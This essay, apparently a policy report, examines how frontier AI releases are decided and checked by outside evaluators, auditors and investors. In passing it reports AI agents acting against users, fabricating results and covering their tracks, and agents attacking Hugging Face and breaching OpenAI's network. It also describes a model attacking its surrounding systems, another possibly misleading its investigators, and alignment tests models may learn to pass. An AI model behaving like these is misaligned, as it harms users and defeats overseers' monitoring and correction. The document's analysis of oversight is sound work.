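*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The two were closely connected. Persistence helps a model finish a difficult job but can also lead it to ignore a boundary, and a filter cannot easily prevent the second without weakening the first. The developer would also lose one of the main claims in a safety case, that the model has shown very few signs of deception.

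This decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if stopping were very expensive. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so customers already had something new to buy. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents. On the other hand, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it, and developers may have cancelled other models without telling anyone. If so, the public record makes them look less careful than they are.

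### The GPT-4o launch and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns* summarises reports, which soon followed, that the company had rushed its safety screening to meet a May release date. In the most specific account, published in July 2024, the Washington Post's sources said that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

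OpenAI's better evidence is in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, where it says that outside red teams had access to versions of the model for several months before deployment. This does not contradict the newspaper, because outsiders could have spent months on early versions while employees had only days to test the final one.

The schedule later became an issue in a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, and that Altman moved up the GPT-4o launch to beat a Google announcement, cutting months of planned safety testing to one week.

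OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the terms of use and got around the safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. No jury had yet heard the case, so the complaint's account of the launch remained an allegation.

If the parents are right about the schedule, OpenAI was careless in May 2024, but it would be hard to show that longer testing would have saved their son. The tests the Washington Post described were for catastrophic risks, and running them for more weeks would probably not have revealed how the model behaves over months with a distressed teenager. OpenAI's release process still had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. (That update came about two weeks after Adam's death,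 so it cannot have contributed.) The larger failing may be that OpenAI did not include this danger among the risks that could stop a launch, which extra time would not have corrected.

### Grok

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card or any other safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish the results at the time. It issued a short model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

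The lack of a report does not prove that xAI skipped the tests, but it left customers to decide whether to use Grok 4 without any evidence to examine. They had particular reason to want some, because the Grok account on X had posted praise of Hitler the day before the launch. xAI apologised and blamed a change in the software around the model, which it said was separate from the model itself. A test of the model alone might well have missed that fault, so the release decision has to cover the whole product.

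Around the start of 2026, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. It posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. The European Commission opened another later that month. These investigations began with suspected breaches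 of the law, which is not the same as a finding that xAI broke it.

The evidence that xAI failed in its diligence is stronger than the evidence against OpenAI in the GPT-4o case. Apps that digitally undress people had been notorious for years, so the misuse was easy to foresee. A tester could have checked for it in an afternoon by uploading a few photographs of consenting adults and asking the model to undress them. Either nobody ran this check, or somebody saw the result and xAI released the feature anyway. xAI restricted the feature within about three weeks of the scandal, which suggests that it could have done so before launch.

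### Competition and the power to say no

A developer that delays a model pays the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's delay costs a company $200 million in sales and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay saves society $500 million on average, so it is worth it. But if the company could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected saving is only $100 million, and a company that looked only at its finances would release the model without delay.

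Shorter release cycles make this worse, because each safety review has to compete with the next launch for the same people. According to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in 2026 under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer. In a memo, the chief research officer acknowledged that demands on safety were increasing and that "release cycles have come down greatly". The merger may bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but it also means that the manager responsible for safety answers to the person responsible for producing new models.

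Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI left with complaints of this kind. Jan Leike, who led a team on controlling very capable AI, said when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Miles Brundage, a senior adviser who left that October, pointed to companies' incentives to cut corners (*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer 2024, covers his departure). Both had seen the process from inside, but people who resign over a policy are not a random sample of the staff. Some reports of decline are also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026).

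According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and it wants shared limits that would also bind its rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments should change the incentives. Shared rules would help, since they would remove much of the penalty for being careful. But their absence is a poor excuse for a weak decision, and OpenAI's own delays in August and September show that one company can hold back for weeks and survive.

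Within a single company, a safety group that the leadership can overrule may not be a real check. One reason to leave the final decision with the leadership is that somebody has to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and a group whose only job is to find risks may refuse too often. The group's advice can also be influential if rejecting it is embarrassing. An executive will hesitate to overrule his own experts if he has to explain why in writing to an independent board.

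That only works if the board is willing to object. OpenAI's committee can delay a launch, and safety decisions are the one area where the nonprofit kept full control after the company's restructuring, according to the critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026). But Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's allies have filled the board that is supposed to be able to dismiss him. If that allegation is right, the committee's formal power may matter little in a dispute with the chief executive.

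OpenAI has chosen a stronger rule for training. Under the September guidelines, which it is still putting into practice, senior leaders review the safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run. The reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If three reviewers each caught half of the unsafe runs and their judgements were independent, together they would miss one in eight. But the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents, so they would miss more.

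OpenAI's published framework still gives the Safety Advisory Group no veto over releases. OpenAI could give the group's advice more weight, without changing who decides, by stating in every system card what the group recommended and whether leadership agreed.

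## Having outsiders check the developer's evidence

The people who approve a release work for the company that wants to sell the model, so customers, investors and governments have good reason to want outsiders to check the evidence. Those outsiders' findings depend mostly on what the developer lets them see, and whoever controls the final text decides which findings the public learns about.

### Four grades of scrutiny

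Suppose a developer states that a monitor watches all its internal coding agents and catches 95% of their dangerous actions. Someone rating the company from public documents could check whether it defined "dangerous" and published a test supporting the 95% figure. Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks this way. Such ratings take few resources, cover many companies at once and are good at revealing missing commitments, but they can't show whether a company keeps the commitments it has made.

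Testers with ordinary access use the product as any customer would. The GAO investigators did this without needing the developers' permission, and the developers could neither prepare for the test nor block the result. This kind of test can prove that a public safeguard fails, but it would reveal nothing about the monitor in the example, because customers never interact with it.

In a review of internal evidence, the developer shows outsiders unpublished documents, records or test results. Reviewers could read the test behind the 95% and notice that staff had planted only crude attacks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot review of the risks from agents they use in-house, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by making up results or covering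 their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outsiders testing the public products would probably have missed most of these. But reviewers can still miss whatever the company's documents leave out, such as a group of agents that nobody connected to the monitor.

A full audit would address that problem by letting the auditors choose what to examine. They could take a list of running agents from the company's servers, draw a sample, check that the monitor covered each one and plant dangerous actions themselves. If 20 of 1,000 agents were running unmonitored, auditors who picked 100 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the developer picked the 100, the chance could be zero even if nobody was hiding anything, because staff asked for examples will naturally take them from the systems with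 the best records.

### How to read a system card

Most outsiders have only the system card, which the developer writes. A careful reader can still learn a lot from it, starting with which version of the model the developer tested. If customers receive a later version, it may be more capable than the card suggests, and its safeguards may be better or worse. Outsiders spent months testing GPT-4o, for example, but may have worked mostly with early versions. The card should also cover the software around the model, since xAI attributed Grok's posts praising Hitler to a fault in such software.

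The statement "an outside organisation tested the model" could describe ten specialists working for two months or two people working for three days, so readers also need to know who did the testing and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually grant special access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. It helps to check whether the testers published their own account, because otherwise the card gives only the developer's summary of what they found.

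Testers should turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and keep them on, as customers will have them, to measure what a criminal could get from the product. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding systems when its production safeguards were off. This is evidence about the model's tendencies, but it doesn't predict what customers will see. If a card omits the safeguard setting, readers can't tell whether a result applies to the model alone or to the product with its safeguards.

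Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon. But readers still need to know what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR opens its reviews with a statement about this, including whether the company removed anything important to METR's findings. Developers could easily do the same in their system cards.

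A card is also much less useful if it arrives late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish the first model card for it (Google's term for a system card) until 16 April, so for 22 days people deciding whether to rely on the model had no card to examine. Critics complained that the card was thin, and Google added more detail later that month. Google explained the delay by saying that the release had been experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. The delay is not evidence that Google skipped the tests. But the public could use the model despite the "experimental" label, and if Google already had the results, it could have published them with little effort.

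Leading developers now normally publish a model card with each release, and California law has required frontier developers to do so since January 2026. OpenAI published its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model came out. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover unreleased models, and the August 2026 report is 186 pages long. A missing card is therefore a stronger warning than it was in 2025. But even a card published on time appears after the company has decided to release the model, so outsiders cannot use it to object beforehand.

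### Letter grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, uses this kind of material to give AI companies letter grades. It has published its AI Safety Index since 2024, with a new edition in summer 2026. For the December 2025 edition, its staff sent eight companies a questionnaire and gathered evidence on them using 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Independent experts graded each company in each area, and the institute combined the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest overall grade, a C+.

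The method depends heavily on disclosure. Two developers could run the same ten tests and get the same results, two of them bad. If one publishes everything and the other publishes nothing, the first will get the better grade, although their models are equally dangerous. This sensibly rewards companies for letting others check their work, but it makes the grade a weak measure of danger, since a company can raise it by publishing more without making anything safer. Questionnaire answers give raters information they could not otherwise get, but those answers are still the company's own claims.

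The institute also has its own position on AI development, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Using outside graders reduces the risk of bias, though the institute still chooses the graders and the indicators. A reader can reasonably take a very low grade as a sign that a company does not want outsiders to check it, but the difference between a C+ and a C probably means very little.

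### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR has gone further than public documents allow. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Alongside the original review, METR published an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside review can therefore improve a company's argument even when nobody can require it.

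In October METR turned to misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. The first of the eight claims behind this argument was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use to do harm unnoticed. Another was that the models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic supported this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it had deliberately designed training to go wrong, an examination of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It also claimed that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. It rated them only "somewhat likely" to work against the unknown,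 pervasive kind, so its argument depended heavily on that kind being absent.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

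Two people who agree that Anthropic's current models are safe can disagree about a more capable successor if their reasons differ. If the current models are safe because they are well aligned, a successor trained in the same way may be safe too, but if they are safe because their abilities are limited, that reassurance weakens as new models become more capable.

METR's doubt about detection is just as serious, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that a sound model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. A developer can report the same pass however often a misaligned model would also pass, but that rate determines how much the result should reassure anyone. If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8.6%. If it would pass only 10% of the time, a pass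 lowers the chance to about 1.2%.

Anthropic acknowledged some of this, listing among the limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often than it knew. It also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review. Claude may well catch errors in an argument, but its opinion is poor evidence on whether it is misaligned.

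Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they may have missed better evidence elsewhere in the company. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

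Two further reviews appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic had given METR much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters because a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the risk becomes high.

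The public can check little of the reasoning in the companion piece. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up, which is believable because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could be useful to a rival. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot choose between interpretations of evidence they have not seen. The public could see less of the evidence than in October, even though METR's own access had improved a great deal since then.

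### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

The investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face shows how much the terms of access matter. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. OpenAI also set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' breach of OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

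The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore say almost nothing about whether OpenAI had been careful, though they could say a lot about what the agents had done. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

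METR wants more than this for a full investigation, according to The Decoder. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. This could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received unredacted records, although most were missing a small part of the agent's activity. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

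The longer stay improved the result. At first the investigators had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their records. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity, though even a perfect result on 100 messages would have left room for about 3% to be missing. An auditor would make this kind of check, and nobody could have made it with the records from the first visit.

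The investigators took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They used it to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, and inspected only a small number of extracts by hand. They therefore depended on OpenAI for their main tool, which was also one of the models under suspicion. They found that Sol's assessments often favored the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators said that, apart from the gaps they noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

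Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with the companies, and that their own conduct might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They said these considerations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stood by their findings. Even honest investigators have a reason to be agreeable when they need a developer's invitation.

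### How independent is METR?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

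The bluntest criticism came before the team arrived, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The essay answers no, arguing that METR is not really independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. It quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

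Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The point about staff is also fair, but auditors never check everything, and six people who choose their own samples can learn more than sixty who read what the company gives them. The evidence on independence is mixed. METR published a harsh judgement of Anthropic's report while the company held a veto, which a captured reviewer would probably have avoided. But in both its October and November reviews of the August report, METR also agreed that the risk was low, the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. That conclusion may be correct, but outsiders have no good way to check.

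Repeatable tests would make this less of a problem, since a second team could rerun them instead of trusting the first. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Several evaluators with different friends and sources of income would be harder to influence than one, provided that Anthropic does not decide which of their findings the public sees.

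### What a full audit would require

The most detailed plan for stronger outside checks is a January 2026 proposal whose lead author is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser. Other contributors work for METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. They know the field well, and some of their employers would stand to gain from a market in audits.

Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. They would examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would need access to the models' internals, training processes,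 governance records and staff to do this. An auditor's conclusion would carry conditions and lapse when they no longer held, as a safety case should. The board would get the full report, and the public might get a shortened one.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of early 2026. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as the minimum for all frontier AI.
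- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less for granted and check more claims directly. The methods and organisations it needs do not yet exist.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

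In the example of the internal monitor, an AAL-1 audit might test the copy of the monitor that the company supplies. At AAL-2, the auditors would also look at company records and talk to staff to find out which agents the monitor covers. At AAL-3, they might confirm this by inspecting the computer systems directly. An AAL-4 audit would have to rule out that the company was running a second, hidden set of agents, which is much harder to prove.

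To protect independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would face a waiting period. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A new non-profit body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as a similar board does for American accounting firms.

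Payment is the least settled part of outside auditing. If the developer pays, the auditor risks losing a customer by being strict. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations don't include a specific model. METR's policy of taking no fee avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but somebody else then has to fund the work, and donors may not want to pay for routine inspections of very rich companies.

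Practice at the end of 2026 is uneven by this standard. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, but Anthropic decides how long the evaluators stay and can redact their findings. OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face inquiry and kept its own conduct out of scope, terms that no auditor could accept under the proposal. Most outside assessments used only public information and products when the proposal appeared, so even AAL-1 would be a large step for many developers.

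Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), where she argues that talk of auditing is premature. Accountants have rules to apply, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. She thinks the evidence itself should be public, because a field cannot develop standards from judgements that nobody else can examine. Anthropic's November redactions illustrate the difficulty.

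Cotra's objection is strong against an auditor's certificate that a model is "safe", but weaker against audits of plain facts, such as whether a monitor was running, which version a team tested or whether an executive overruled the safety staff. Auditors can establish these facts without any theory of misalignment, and several of the failures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involved facts of this kind.

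### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American securities brokers under government oversight. The industry would fund the body, which would develop tests for frontier models. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and mandatory later, The Decoder reports. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the rules would apply to frontier models from any country, including those with published weights, and the body would regularly update the tests that determine which models count as frontier models.

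Kahn (2026) saw momentum building for the idea within a week, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body in September. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the different positions their leaders had started from. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

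A shared body could solve some of the problems that METR faces. If every developer paid it a compulsory fee, no developer would choose or pay its own examiner, and the examiner would not need to stay on friendly terms with developers to get access. Standard tests would also make companies easier to compare. But the industry would still fund the examiner, and the largest companies would have the most staff to send to the committees that write the tests. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams such rules would require. A smaller rival might have to hire them.

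The voluntary phase looks like the weakest part of the plan. Hassabis expects developers to value the prestige of having a model that counts as frontier, and some surely would. But a company with a worrying result would have the most to lose from a review and could stay out. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* identifies only one incentive for foreign developers, which is that they would eventually need the body's approval to deploy in the United States. That might persuade a company with many American customers, but it would do little about a developer that publishes its weights abroad, since anyone could download them. Brookings, the Washington think tank, urged governments to accept the industry's earlier offer of standards at the G7 summit but make it enforceable, and the same advice applies here.

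Even a mandatory review before release would come too late for some dangers. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a body that reviewed only models intended for release would have had no reason to examine it. Catching such a case would require the right to inspect training and internal use, which Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors. Developers will probably resist that more than any test of a finished model.

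## How private investors examine a developer's safety

Private investors, unlike METR and other outside evaluators, can withhold money until a developer answers their questions about safety. Frontier models are so expensive to train that developers have to raise money repeatedly, and each round gives investors another chance to ask. What they learn depends on how much they invest, what the contract says and how many others want the same shares.

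### Who can ask for what

Much of the private money in young AI companies comes from venture capital funds. A fund's general partner chooses the companies and manages the investments. The limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, supply most of the money and take no part in running the fund.

One investor usually leads each funding round. It negotiates the main terms, requests documents from the company, and often gets a seat on the board. A director can see far more than an ordinary shareholder, including any safety reports that reach the board. But directors have to keep the company's secrets, so a venture capitalist on the board may know about an incident and be unable to tell the fund's limited partners.

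Other large investors depend on their contracts for information. According to MoFo ScaleUp's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, a law firm's guide, companies typically give information rights only to "Major Investors", those with holdings above an agreed size. These investors commonly receive annual and quarterly accounts, a budget and an updated list of who owns what, none of which would reveal that a model had escaped from a test. Some contracts also let them request information about the company's business or prospects, which is the most natural way for them to ask about safety. A few large investors may send an observer to board meetings, but the company can exclude the observer to protect trade secrets or legal advice, and a serious safety incident could easily involve both.

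Companies also refuse these rights to competitors, and in AI some of the biggest investors build rival models. Google held about 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or observer, according to the investment platform Allocations' account of court disclosures from early 2025. A small investor usually has no information rights. It can ask questions before it invests, but afterwards it depends on public documents and whatever the company chooses to send.

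Limited partners are even further removed from the developer. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), a legal study of venture capital, quotes a sample agreement in which limited partners accept that the general partner may learn a company's secrets and not share them. Limited partners have the most influence when the general partner is raising a new fund and wants their money. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, investors' contractual rights typically end when the company goes public.

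### The inquiry in order

Venture investors begin with the founders' own materials and some interviews. If they are interested, they sign a term sheet, a short document setting out the price and main conditions, and then check the company more thoroughly. In a survey of nearly 900 venture investors that Aran and Packin cite, the average investment took 118 hours of work and 83 days to close. The three investigators at OpenAI spent about 144 working hours between them on a single incident. Investors therefore have to choose their safety questions carefully.

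Before the term sheet, investors usually want to know whether the product works and sells. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026) suggests first asking for an unscripted demonstration, the profit margin on AI revenue, and the names of the three biggest customers. These requests would expose a company that was faking its AI, but a developer with a dangerous model could satisfy all of them. An investor in a frontier developer should also ask which test result would have stopped the last release, and who had the authority to stop it. Even if the developer has never held a model back, its managers should be able to describe a close decision. It also helps to call former safety staff whom the company did not offer as references.

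**Before signing the final contract**, the lead investor sends its request list, and the company puts the documents in a data room, a secure online folder. The failures described earlier suggest what to ask for:

| Request | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| The safety framework and every earlier version | The company loosened a limit just as a model approached it, and cannot explain why |
| Internal test reports and the record of the last release decision | Investors may see only the published system card, or leaders overruled the safety staff without writing down their reasons |
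| A log of incidents and near misses, including those at testing partners | The log is empty |
| A list of internal agents and high-risk tests, with who monitors each and who can stop it | Nobody knows how many agents run without a monitor |
| Contracts with outside evaluators | The company chooses what they examine and can block publication |
| Insurance policies and promises to compensate customers | The insurance excludes harm done by AI agents |

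A company that runs thousands of agents and has logged no near misses probably isn't looking for them, since METR found dozens of incidents at the four developers it reviewed. The investor should also interview the head of safety without the chief executive in the room, and compare that account with the chief executive's.

The investor can turn some of these answers into promises in the contract. The company could state that it has disclosed every serious incident, which would give the investor a legal claim if the statement were false, and agree to report new incidents within a few days. Many deals start from NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*, the American venture industry's standard contracts. The latest revision makes it easier to pay in stages as a company meets agreed milestones. Its summary of changes does not mention AI safety, but an investor could use staged payments to hold back half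 the money until an outside team has tested the company's containment. The milestone should be completing the test and reporting the result, because a company that had to pass to get the money would have a reason to choose an easy test. Similarly, a clause that let the investor withdraw after any reported incident would encourage the company to hide incidents.

An investor has much less leverage after closing because it has already paid. It can still ask the same questions every quarter and look for changes, such as a growing share of agents without monitors or a run of departures from the safety team. Venture firms seldom control the companies they fund, though together they can hold a majority, as Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* points out. Investors often have no real opportunity to insist on anything until the next funding round.

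### What the existing tools cover

Several groups have published tools to make questions about AI risk routine. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of founders and investors, launched voluntary commitments alongside Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary. Axios (2023) reported that 35 investors signed up, including Lux Capital and General Catalyst. They promised to consider the coalition's protocol in due diligence and to encourage the companies they fund to adopt it, the journalist Ben Sherry reported. The protocol covers governance, transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, testing, and continuing improvement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler later counted more than 100 signatories and expected the investors among them to look for evidence of red-teaming.

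A promise to take something into account is easy to keep. The effort was also partly meant to prevent regulation that some investors feared would reduce their returns, and it seems to have slowed. The coalition's weekly AI updates stopped in March 2024, and by the end of August 2025 the Responsible Innovation Labs newsletter had carried only four more posts, two of them about American elections. Signatories may have kept using the protocol, but outsiders can't easily tell.

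Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that invests only in AI, published its own framework in October 2023, a spreadsheet that covers social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance, and technical risk. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, two of the firm's staff, explains that investors score each danger by its likelihood and magnitude and then consider how to reduce it. Such scores can hide catastrophes. If an investor multiplies two ratings from 1 to 5, a very unlikely disaster (1 × 5) and a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) both score 5, although the disaster could be a million times worse.

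Hemmadi (2023) reports in *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool* that Radical did not say how much risk should stop an investment. Radical had backed Cohere, whose safety framework later scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Radical may have pressed Cohere in private, but Cohere still had no strong published safety policy by 2025.

The newest of these tools is a set of due diligence questions that ReframeVenture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute released in December 2025. The first two are networks of venture investors, and the third is a non-profit that focuses on people's control over their data. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes questions about data, governance, dependence on particular suppliers or models, and users' trust. The makers call the set a first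 version. It is meant to help investors decide what to investigate further, so they should not simply send it to founders as a form.

The same groups surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house (ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*). Fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026). The organisers sent the survey to their own networks, whose members are probably more interested in the subject than most investors, so the wider industry may well do worse.

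Critics say such tools cover bias and privacy but neglect dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and the evidence mostly supports them. Project Liberty Institute's description of the new toolkit mentions neither danger, and the toolkit's makers advertised an accompanying guide to how AI works as having "no superintelligence talk" (Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025)). ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*, an account of interviews with 26 large limited partners, lists bias, data licensing, privacy, misinformation and hallucinations as the specific risks to address. PRI's *Responsible Investment DDQ for Venture Capital Limited Partners*, an older questionnaire, covers environmental, social and governance risks in general.

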